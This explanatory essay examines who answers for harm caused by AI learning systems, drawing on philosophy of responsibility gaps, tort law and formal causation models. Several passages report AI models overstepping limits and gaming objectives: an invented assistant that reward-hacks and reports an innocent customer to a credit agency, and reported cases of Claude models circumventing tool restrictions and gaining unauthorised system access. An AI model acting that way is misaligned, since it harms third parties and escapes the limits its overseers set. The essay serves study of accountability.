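# Layers of abstraction between programmer intent and algorithmic action, and what they do to responsibility for harm

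## What stands between an instruction and what a learning system does

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training, on examples or by trial and error, and only partly from rules a programmer wrote. AI assistants that answer letters, write code and fill in forms on websites are learning systems. People steer them by stating goals. A company describes in a document what a product is for, its engineers turn the description into a score for the training process to raise, and months later a customer types a request. The system then takes specific actions that none of these people wrote down, and some of those actions cause harm.

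Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about who should answer for harm caused by a learning system. Much of the disagreement concerns the stages, or layers, between a person's intention and the system's action. At each layer, someone or something fills in what the previous layer left open. A designer six layers removed from a harmful act may seem less responsible for it than a person who did it by hand, because the designer seems less of a cause, less able to foresee the harm, and less appropriate to blame or sue.

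The dispute has reached international policy. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel published a preliminary report on AI. In one passage, the panel names design and deployment decisions, rather than individual outputs, as the primary drivers of harm. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, calls that passage sensible but complains that the panel undermines it elsewhere by defining AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. Salvaggio expects governments to repeat the omission in policies based on the report.

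### Three senses of "responsible"

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. A hard frost can be causally responsible for a burst pipe without being to blame for it. Moral responsibility means that blame or praise would be appropriate. Legal responsibility means that a court may punish someone or make them pay, even if nobody thinks they acted immorally. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the finer distinctions made by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. He also counted as kinds of responsibility the duties that come with a role, such as a safety engineer's, and the capacity to understand what a norm requires and act accordingly.

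Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the newer entry of the same title in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012). The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it. They must also have known, or been able to consider, what the action might lead to, and they must have been free to act otherwise. People commonly excuse themselves by denying one of these conditions, saying that the outcome would have happened anyway, that they could not have known, or that they had no choice.

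Of the conditions for responsibility, computing makes causation and knowledge the hardest to establish. Many people contribute to one system, so it is hard to say who did what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Designers decide how a system will treat people they will never meet, sometimes years later, and buyers use the product in ways its makers did not imagine. Freedom comes up less often, though an engineer who builds what a manager ordered may well claim to have had little choice. If no one could control or foresee a harm, there may be a responsibility gap, in which it seems that someone should answer for the harm but no one meets the conditions.

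The jurist Tony Honoré held that people are responsible for all the outcomes of their conduct, even the unforeseeable ones, because those outcomes are part of who they are. Owen (2009), in *Figuring Foreseeability*, discusses this view at length but keeps to the more common one, that blame makes sense only if the person could have foreseen that this kind of harm might follow.

### One instruction, followed from the wish to the act

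Suppose a wholesaler sells vases to florists, who always pay late. Some years ago, its bookkeeper might have bought a reminder program in which a programmer had written a rule to send letter B when an invoice is more than thirty days overdue. The program would send that letter even to a florist who was withholding payment because half her vases arrived broken. Anyone with the source code could find the line that sent the letter, look up who wrote it, and see that no line checks for disputes. Such a line exists even in a large program, though finding it may take weeks and it may be in a component that another firm supplied.

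Suppose the bookkeeper instead uses an AI assistant and tells it to "reduce unpaid invoices". A week later the assistant fills in a form on a credit agency's website to report the florist as a defaulter, although nobody wrote an instruction to report anyone. Her bank turns down her loan.

It began at the developer, the company that trained the model inside the assistant. The people there wanted small firms to get the money owed to them, promptly and without losing customers over it. A wish like this is imprecise. Nobody asked them about broken vases, though they would have known at once what they wanted.

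The product team then wrote a **specification**: the assistant reduces the number of unpaid invoices. A specification is what the designer wrote down, in natural language, code or a reward signal, as opposed to what the designer wanted. This one doesn't define what counts as reducing or which methods are off limits, so the engineers who read it fill the gaps with their own common sense. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) treats this step as a general problem for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools over many steps. It proposes intent compilation, which means turning a partly specified purpose into documents or rules that people can inspect and that bind what the agent does, but no one did this in the invoice case.

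Training needs a number, so the engineers chose an **objective function**, the quantity that training raises or lowers. Theirs was simple. In a simulated set of accounts, count the unpaid invoices at the start, count them again after thirty days, and reward the model with the difference:

reward = unpaid at day 0 − unpaid at day 30

An invoice leaves the unpaid list when a customer pays what they owe, when the assistant cancels the invoice, or when a customer who owes nothing pays out of fear. The formula gives all three the same credit, and the assistant learns whichever behaviour scores best. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

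Next came the **training data and the learning process**. A model of this sort has a huge number of numerical parameters, which together determine its output for any given input. In training, a program gives the model a piece of text to continue or a task to attempt, scores the result, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that should improve the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Typically the model first learns to predict text, then practises tasks for reward. The developer chooses the texts and tasks, but the model's habits result from the repeated adjustments. If letters that mention credit agencies tend to get invoices paid, training makes the model more likely to mention them, and no one at the developer need notice. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for examining the insides of models and so has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, describes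 the way a developer's choices of data and objective influence the result as "mysterious, opaque", and something people learn about mostly in retrospect. Its complaint is about the link between choice and result, and developers still make the choices.

A second company, the deployer, put the model into its accounting software. It wrote a **system prompt**, standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before any user's request. The prompt described a billing assistant that should be courteous and use the tools provided. The deployer also chose those tools: email, the ledger and a web browser. It added the browser so that the assistant could look up postal addresses but didn't specify what else the browser was for, so the model fell back on habits from training.

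The bookkeeper then made the **user's request**, which was three words long. She assumed the assistant would send reminders, as she would have done. She did not mention the broken vases, which she had discussed with the florist by phone. A human colleague might have asked whether any invoices were in dispute, but the model treated the list as complete.

The last layer was the **model's choice of means**. The assistant read the ledger, drafted emails, got no reply from the florist, found the agency's website and submitted the form. No person decided anything at this layer, although the deployer could have required the bookkeeper's approval before the assistant sent anything outside the firm. The model's parameters and the text in its context determined everything that the people had left open.

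The florist example is invented, but developers report comparable behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's own testing and use of its Claude models. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and it worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In other cases it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

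In July 2026, Anthropic reported more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these partly to the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" and partly to failures of operational security. An outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access, and Anthropic was deliberately running them without their usual safeguards against hacking. The models' choice of means was therefore only one cause of the incidents, alongside the way people had set up the tests.

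### Why nobody can point to the line

If the florist's lawyer obtained all the developer's source code, she would find one program that multiplies numbers and another that ran the training, and neither contains anything about credit agencies. The same code, with different parameters, would run an assistant that never reported anyone. The behaviour comes from the parameters, which no one typed, and the action resulted from a calculation over a very large number of them.

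Interpretability researchers try to work out what such calculations mean. An early group at Anthropic compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Progress has been slow. At the start of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes this research, Anthropic writes of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, in part because the company now needs to find out why its models misbehaved in particular incidents. Such an investigation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its surroundings drove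 the decision.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026) discusses more hopeful work, in which Goodfire argued that the individual units of a network, its neurons, are easier to interpret than people had assumed. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its error score by only 2.9%, and automatically generated descriptions of when a neuron fires helped to predict its behaviour. The essay praises the work but cautions that no one outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs.

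Someone who finds the faulty line in the reminder program learns both why the program acted and who made it act that way. Interpretability may one day explain why a trained model acted, but even a complete explanation would not identify who wrote the parameters, because nobody did. People did make the rest of the system. They chose the reward formula, added the browser, and decided that the assistant could submit forms without approval. A court that wants to hold a person responsible has to look at those decisions, and it has some old tools for doing so.

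### Cause, foreseeability and fault

A **but-for cause** is something without which the harm would not have happened. This is the dominant test of factual causation in English and American law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The test excludes very few people, and several people can be causes of the same harm. The florist would probably have her loan if any one of the reward formula, the browser or the bookkeeper's three words had been absent.

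Courts therefore add a requirement of proximate cause, which has no equally precise definition. It excludes harms that are too remote, freakish or coincidental. Under one of its rules, an earlier actor escapes liability when a later person does the harm freely and with serious fault, usually on purpose. Because that person must be a responsible human agent, the rule does not obviously cover a model's choice of means, though it could cover a user who set out to ruin the florist.

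**Foreseeability** concerns whether a reasonable person in the same position would have expected harm of that kind. The standard statement comes from the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound*. Furnace oil escaped from a ship into a bay, molten metal from a wharf ignited it, and the wharf burned. The trial judge had found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water, and the Privy Council held that they were not liable in negligence for the fire. The damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The judges added that it would also be wrong to let someone escape liability for indirect damage if he could reasonably have foreseen the intervening events, which matters a good deal for layers of abstraction.

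The test is weak because its result depends on how one describes the harm. Owen defends foreseeability as essential to fault, yet repeats the old complaint that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing". Hardly anyone would have predicted that the assistant would report this florist to that agency over broken vases, but it is much easier to predict that an assistant trained only to shrink a list of debts might press someone who owes nothing.

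Fault comes in degrees. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a pattern for criminal statutes, has four, from the gravest down:

- A person acts **purposely** who has the result as a conscious object, like an engineer who wanted florists to lose their loans.
- A person acts **knowingly** who is aware that the result is practically certain.
- A person acts **recklessly** who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer who saw the assistant threaten customers in testing, and released it anyway, might fit.
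- A person acts **negligently** who should have been aware of such a risk and was not, where the failure falls far below reasonable care.

These grades apply in criminal law. Civil courts also use the word negligence, but with a less demanding standard, and a defendant must pay for some kinds of harm even without being at fault.

The person at fault for a harm can also be different from the person who caused it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, cited in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, observed that when a computer causes harm, the designer is typically at fault, while the user most plainly caused it. In the invoice case, the engineers picked a crude score and the bookkeeper pressed the key.

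A case like the florist's raises four questions that require evidence about real systems and real people. Do the layers reduce causation, so that an early decision contributes less to the eventual harm? Do they reduce foresight, or only foresight of the details? Do they change how people behave, so that someone will ask a machine for a result they would not have brought about by hand? And do they change who gets the blame, and who pays for the loan?

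## The philosophical argument that nobody is responsible, and the replies

Some philosophers think that when a learning system does harm, the search for a responsible person can fail altogether, however carefully anyone conducts it. Most of them start from an argument that Andreas Matthias made in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He wrote about lifts, toy robots and Mars rovers, but the reasoning would cover the invoice assistant too:

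1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict or sufficiently control its later behaviour.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for that behaviour.
4. Society cannot do without such machines, so it faces a growing class of harms for which nobody answers.

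Matthias bases the requirement of knowledge and control on how people treat ordinary machines. The manufacturer tells the buyer in the operating manual what the machine will do. The buyer can then control it, and by switching it on she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, he can blame the maker. Sometimes people hold neither party responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole during a Martian sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. They call it an accident and share the cost.

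Matthias argues that learning machines make such cases much more common. He imagines a lift system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest possible waiting times, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child while doing so. Matthias asks why anyone should blame the manufacturer, or the parents who switched the dog on.

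His medical example fits the argument less well. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no pathologist, and its programmers designed it to miss almost no cancers, which means it raises more false alarms. A false alarm can do real harm to a healthy patient, but the programmers foresaw the false alarms and chose them as the lesser evil. If they have an excuse, it is that they chose well rather than that they had no control.

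### From coder to creator

Matthias goes through the history of programming, one technique at a time, to show that makers lose control. This is an early layer-by-layer version of the claim that distance weakens responsibility.

He begins with the programmer as coder, who types every statement the machine executes. She can explain each one, other people can check her explanation, and any error is hers. In an expert system, such as a program for diagnosing faults in motors, she writes facts and rules, and a search procedure combines them. She no longer controls the order of execution, but she can still read every rule and correct a bad one. A neural network has parameters instead of readable rules, so she can find out what it will do only by testing it on examples.

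The later techniques Matthias describes take away more of the programmer's control. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error while in use, so its maker has to permit mistakes for it to improve. In genetic programming, random variation and selection produce the program itself, which puts an "additional layer of machine-generated code" between the programmer and her product. Autonomous agents act out of their maker's sight, and she may hear of a fault too late to intervene. By this stage she has become a "creator of software organisms" rather than a coder, and the control she has given up passes to the machine and to the people and circumstances it meets.

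Matthias returned to this history in *From coder to creator* (2009). He added that no human supervisor can check such machines' decisions in real time, because the machines have better sensors, faster processing and perfect memory. He also proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility.

The invoice assistant shares some features with both the neural network and the agent. It is less like the lift, because developers usually stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it. The developer could have tested the same model that reported the florist for as long as they wanted.

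Matthias answers the point about testing in a footnote. He argues that tests give only statistics, and that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, so it does not help to settle who is responsible. But a company that knows one in ten thousand of its brakes will fail knows something relevant to whether it should sell them, even if it cannot say which car will crash. In another footnote Matthias concedes that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers, but he calls this "a different point". It is surely the main point about the manufacturer's responsibility, since the manufacturer sold the lifts.

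### Weapons

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic, but Sparrow concluded that armies should not deploy weapons of this kind.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned. It identified the soldiers correctly and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges. He considers whom to charge when an AI does it.

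Sparrow argues that the programmers deserve blame only if they were negligent, and they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. A system that learns from experience will also make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer in such a way that people would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but understand too little to deserve punishment.

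Sparrow holds that in a just war someone must be able to answer for each death, because otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin. Deploying the weapon is therefore unfair to the people it may kill. An army could make the commander answer regardless, but that would be unfair to the commander.

Sparrow concedes in his discussion of the commander that a weapon that was merely unpredictable might be much like long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who orders the barrage accepts that risk. Sparrow distinguishes his case from artillery by supposing that the weapon really chooses its own targets, in a sense he admits is somewhat mysterious. If he is right about artillery, the unpredictability Matthias describes does not by itself excuse the person who puts a machine to work, in war or elsewhere.

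Refusing to use the weapons may not avoid responsibility either. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute, argues that a commander who rejects AI where it could reasonably have reduced civilian harm accepts a foreseeable and avoidable harm. This argument assumes that the AI would reduce civilian harm. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, disputes his hopes for more accurate targeting. It adds that armies mostly combine people with machines rather than relying on a single automated weapon. If so, Sparrow's example of an aircraft that makes its decision without human involvement is unusual.

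### Many hands

Having many contributors can be as much of a problem for responsibility as having nobody in control. In 1996, eight years before Matthias's article, Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and her explanation doesn't depend on machines that learn. She described four barriers to accountability: many people contribute to a program (the problem of "many hands"), people think of bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own their programs without accepting liability for what the programs do.

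*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a partly automated car. One company makes the car, another its digital systems and perhaps a third the machine learning, which uses data from other drivers. One government agency sets standards, another regulates traffic and a third licenses the driver. If the car crashes, each may have a genuine excuse, even though together they could have prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies produced responsibility gaps like this long before AI, though AI adds new versions.

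In Matthias's cases, nobody knows enough to prevent the harm. In the problem of many hands, the necessary knowledge may exist but be scattered. The bookkeeper knew about the broken vases, and any engineer at the developer could have seen that the reward formula rewarded frightening people into paying. If someone had been obliged to put these facts together, the florist might have had her loan. Record-keeping and clear duties can therefore help a good deal with the problem of many hands, but they cannot supply the knowledge missing in Matthias's cases.

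### Does responsibility require control?

Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) describes several replies to Matthias that reject his starting point. Matteo Santoro, Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini observed that people already answer for outcomes they could not control, for instance under strict liability, where a court can make someone pay for harm without proof of fault. Others say that answering for dangerous products is part of being an engineer.

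Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, objects that strict liability does not settle who is to blame. The owner of a cow that tramples a neighbour's crops may have to pay for them, but the rule explicitly involves no judgement that he deserves blame. Goetze is right. Strict liability can compensate the florist, but it leaves the gap in moral responsibility unfilled.

Johannes Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control. On his view, as Oimann and Tollon summarise it in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), a commander who has no control over the harm an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk of that harm, and this is enough to make her responsible. On this view there is no responsibility gap, which fits ordinary moral judgement. A drunk driver does not control whether a child runs into the road, but nobody accepts that as an excuse. The reply is less useful when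 the risk was small and worth taking. If the developer had tested the assistant thoroughly and limited its tools, and the florist had lost her loan anyway, control over the risk would not make the developer blameworthy.

Daniel Tigard's denial of a responsibility gap is more fundamental and depends on an idea that the philosopher P. F. Strawson put forward in 1962. Most philosophers had assumed that people may hold a person responsible because she already is responsible, thanks to abilities such as control. On Strawson's account, the practice of holding one another responsible, with its resentment, gratitude and demands for explanation, determines who is responsible. Tigard adds that this practice is varied and flexible enough to accommodate new technology, so he sees no gap.

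The obvious objection is that a practice of blaming can be mistaken, since toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them. Followers of Strawson usually reply that the reaction must also be fitting. They then have to explain what makes resentment towards an engineer fitting, which seems hard to do without asking what she knew and could have done.

Oimann and Tollon stay neutral on whether responsibility gaps exist. Of the writers they examined, all those who believe in the gap think that being responsible comes first, and none holds Strawson's view. They conclude that much of the dispute is an old one about the nature of responsibility. If so, better knowledge of neural networks will not settle it. They also complain that the debate has mostly concerned weapons and vehicles in general terms, with little attention to what particular systems can do.

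### Does a learning machine escape its makers' knowledge?

Hill (2018), in *Assessing Responsibility for Program Output*, argues that programs only carry out decisions that people made earlier and elsewhere. When a stock-trading program sells everything in a falling market, someone decided beforehand at what loss it should sell. Hill extends this to deep learning because designers select the examples that the system has to match, and someone planned the search even when a system looks for patterns without such examples.

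This is a useful corrective to headlines about machines with minds of their own, but the fact that the assistant decided nothing does not mean that a person decided to report the florist. Hill acknowledges that whether programmers are responsible for the "distant eventualities" of their code is a significant further question, and Matthias's argument is about those eventualities.

Kroll (2018) gives a better answer in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, arguing that people who say they cannot understand a system focus too much on its mechanism. Someone decided that the system was fit for a purpose. That person must have had reasons, and other people can examine them without tracing the system's calculations. Suppose a lender's model has learned that well-dressed applicants tend to repay their loans. The correlation may be strong, but good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a competent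 review would reject the model. If the lender never reviewed the model, its ignorance was a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness". Kroll calls it malpractice to put an inadequate system to use.

Kroll compares software development with medicine. Doctors cannot foresee the result of every treatment, yet their profession holds them to a standard of care and punishes those who fall short. Kroll thinks that calling the effects of software unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". For the invoice assistant, his approach would mean asking the developer why it thought a model rewarded for shortening a list was fit to deal with customers, and the deployer why a billing program needed an unrestricted browser. Both could answer these questions without any progress in interpretability.

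Kroll denies that opacity creates a responsibility gap, and he seems to be right about careless developers and deployers. Matthias considers responsibility for the harmful act itself, whereas Kroll looks at the earlier decision to use the system, which people did control. But a careful company will sometimes release a system that does harm, and Kroll's argument does not cover that case because there was no malpractice.

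Peter Königs thinks these remaining cases are tolerable. Other authors sometimes count him among those who deny the gap, but Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), quotes him as granting that such gaps "may indeed arise". In his view, anyone who was negligent, reckless or malicious is to blame in the usual way, however autonomous the machine, so gaps can arise only when nobody was. He says "we need not be too concerned" about those cases.

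Champagne considers this position incoherent. He compares a responsibility gap that troubles nobody to a calamity that bothers nobody, since both terms imply that something is wrong. He also rejects the claim that negligent makers stay responsible. He argues that a truly autonomous robot's actions have no causal connection with its makers, and that if it spontaneously murdered people, it would make no difference whether Boston Dynamics, the Taliban or Disney had built it.

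The argument from the word "gap" proves little. In Matthias's own example, a rover is lost in a sandstorm and no one is to blame, and people can live with that. The claim about causes is more serious, but Champagne can make it only about robots that are autonomous in a "free-will-like" sense, and he says that nobody has yet built a robot that can make its own decisions. Who built the invoice assistant mattered a great deal, because people gave it its goal, used rewards to encourage the habits with which it pursued that goal, and supplied its browser.

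### Does anyone have to accept a gap?

Johnson argues that even if engineers build machines that no one understands or controls, it does not follow that nobody will be responsible for them. People would have to decide to put such machines into service and, separately, to accept an arrangement in which no human is responsible for them, and the first decision does not commit them to the second.

Johnson thinks Matthias and Sparrow write as though technology could develop in only one way, when funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence what engineers build. She cites a 2012 US Defense Department report that favoured robots that support human decisions rather than robots that act more independently. Accountability is also something people arrange. One party owes another an explanation, the other may question and judge it, and consequences may follow. Licensed engineers, for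 example, are legally liable for the designs they sign. Johnson worries that talk of an inevitable responsibility gap will make people comfortable with having no one to hold to account.

Johnson denies that a gap is inevitable, but not that one is possible, so her claim is weaker than Tigard's. Developers and the public could drift into accepting a gap, but in her view human choices would then be the cause, not technical complexity.

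Matthias could reply that he never doubted society could make engineers answer for harm, but objected that doing so would be unjust. Johnson's article does not fully answer this objection, because people can agree on an unjust arrangement. Kroll's argument makes the answer more convincing. If a company knowingly releases something it cannot control, it is fair to demand an account of that decision, whatever the machine later does.

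### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Other replies accept that the gap Matthias and Sparrow describe exists and try to fill it. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose "blank check" responsibility. Before an army deploys autonomous robots, a person of high military or political rank publicly agrees to answer for everything the robots do, normal or abnormal. The reward is the prestige of the office, and the person's informed consent distinguishes the arrangement from scapegoating. Champagne and Tonkens argue only that Sparrow was too hasty in concluding that no one could answer for such weapons, and they do not endorse using them.

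Consent of this kind settles who will face the consequences, but it may not make anyone blameworthy. A man who agrees to pay his brother's speeding fines does not become guilty of speeding. Sparrow also held that grieving relatives are entitled to know the reasons for a death, and a general who only signed a document in advance cannot give them any. The proposal may work better as an incentive. Champagne argues in his 2025 paper that companies will put safety first, or severely limit their use of AI, only if they publicly accept real consequences beforehand.

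Goetze, too, accepts that there may be nobody to blame, and looks for a duty that does not depend on blame. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, people would think they did not understand what it means to be a parent. Goetze also borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People would expect the driver to feel differently from a bystander.

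Goetze calls the relationship in these cases moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. The duty is stronger when the connection is more central to someone's identity. Developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, write the reward function and judge when training is complete. When a system does harm, they should apologise, compensate, explain what happened and correct the system, or perhaps stop making it. They may also take some credit when a system does good, as the owner of a heroic dog does.

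This would help the florist a good deal, because she could expect an apology and a corrected credit record without first proving that someone was at fault. But the developers' choice of data and reward, which entangles them, might also show that they were careless, and a company may well prefer an apology to an inquiry. Goetze's duty should therefore supplement the question of fault, not replace it. Goetze also gives no rule for dividing the duty among many entangled people.

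### Four gaps

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsibility", which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide into four kinds. AI can open a gap in any of them:

| Kind of responsibility | What may be missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | A road crash that nobody could individually have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her reasons to other people | A doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient |
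| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | A government that relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists, who consider only culpability and regard the gap as intractable. Deflationists dismiss the gap as a false problem and overlook the other three kinds of gap. Solutionists expect a new technique or a new law to solve the whole problem. For instance, a tool that explains a diagnosis may help a doctor answer her patient, but it will not make an engineer care about patients. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend "meaningful human control", by which they mean designing whole systems of people and machines to follow the relevant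 human reasons and suit human capacities.

The division also shows how much each reply achieves. Himmelreich and Kroll narrow the culpability gap to cases where everyone took proper care. A blank check or strict liability provides someone to hold liable for the harm, but no one who can explain the decision. Goetze's entangled developer owes an explanation, but she may be unable to explain much if the model is opaque.

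The gap in active responsibility arises before any harm occurs, and it can exist even when people can be blamed for the harm afterwards. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that the gaps are connected, because the more often designers and operators can legitimately avoid blame, the less reason they have to be careful. An engineer who believes nobody could hold her responsible for what a learning system does may not bother to ask how an invoice leaves the list.

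## What formal models of causation say about long chains

The florist's lawyer could show fairly easily that the reward formula, the browser and the bookkeeper's request were all but-for causes of the lost loan. She would find it harder to say whether the reward formula contributed less than the request because it came months earlier. Since 2001, a small group of computer scientists has tried to define causation and responsibility precisely enough to calculate the answer.

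### Variables, equations and interventions

Their tool is the structural causal model, which describes a situation with variables and equations. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces it with a forest fire. One variable is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not. Another is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and a third is 1 if the forest burns. In dry weather either the lightning or the match is enough, so the fire variable equals the larger of the other two:

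fire = max(lightning, match)

If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the fire variable equals the smaller:

fire = min(lightning, match)

These equations work in one direction only, so removing the match may prevent the fire, but putting out the fire does not change whether the match was dropped. To find out what would have happened if the arsonist had stayed at home, the modeller performs an intervention, which means setting the match to 0, leaving the other equations unchanged and working out the result. The wet forest does not burn, so the match was a but-for cause.

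If a match and a lightning strike both ignite a dry forest, and either alone would have burned it, then neither is a cause under the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, dealt with this by asking whether the fire would have depended on the match if something else had been different. It would have if there had been no lightning, so the match is an actual cause, meaning a cause of this particular fire rather than of fires in general.

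A definition of causation must limit which differences the modeller may imagine. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy never misses, so the bottle would have broken without her, yet most people would say that Suzy broke it and Billy did not. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets the modeller hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the modeller holds that fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it, whichever variables the modeller holds fixed.

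This version sets three conditions for an actual cause. The cause and the outcome must both have happened. Changing the cause would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous, which rules out "dropping a match and sneezing". In the dry forest example, the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is part of it.

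None of the conditions depends on the number of steps between cause and outcome. Halpern also proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition he and Pearl have used. If the florist would have had her loan but for the reward formula, then the formula was a cause, however many layers came after it.

Even when each step in a chain causes the next, the first step may not cause the last. In an example that Halpern borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, Billy is in hospital with an illness that will not kill him, though two doses of the medicine would. Monday's doctor treats him, so Tuesday's doctor does not, and because Tuesday's doctor does not, Billy lives. But Monday's treatment did not cause his survival, since he would have lived without it. A lawyer therefore has to test whether the first step caused the last.

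### Three faults and one harm

Causation in this sense is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted to distinguish the voters in an 11–0 election from those in a 6–5 election, and proposed a **degree of responsibility**:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this factor. In a 6–5 vote, any one of the winner's voters could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others must switch before one voter could reverse the result, so each has a degree of 1/6. Anything that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

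Now take an AI agent that deletes a client's records while tidying a company's files. The developer skipped a test that would have shown the model deleting files it could not read. The deployer removed a filter that blocked mass deletion, and the user left the agent running unattended. How responsible each of them is depends on how the faults combine:

| What it took to lose the records | Other changes needed (k) | Responsibility of each |
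|---|---|---|
| All three faults | 0 | 1 |
| Any two of the three | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any one of the three | 2 | 1/3 |

On this measure, when all three faults were necessary, the developer is as responsible as the user, although the developer acted first and knew nothing about the client. The same would be true with thirty necessary faults in a row, so the length of a chain does not by itself reduce responsibility. Responsibility falls only when the faults are redundant, so that the harm would have happened even if one person had behaved well.

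Oddly, redundancy lowers the degree of responsibility assigned to the people at fault. If three companies were each careless enough to destroy the records alone, each gets 1/3, but if each company's carelessness was harmless on its own, each gets 1. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often doesn't allow such a reduction. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the whole $100 from Suzy. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, which seems right, because the number measures how close one person's conduct came to deciding the outcome, and that is only part of what people mean by responsibility.

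The claim about length also depends on the assumption that several people can be fully responsible at once. Some researchers prefer the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a fixed total. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each one the average difference it makes. Three necessary faults then get 1/3 each and thirty get 1/30 each, so every extra contributor does reduce the developer's share. This is a sensible way to split a bill, but a smaller share does not mean the skipped test mattered any less to whether the client kept the records.

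### What the developer believed

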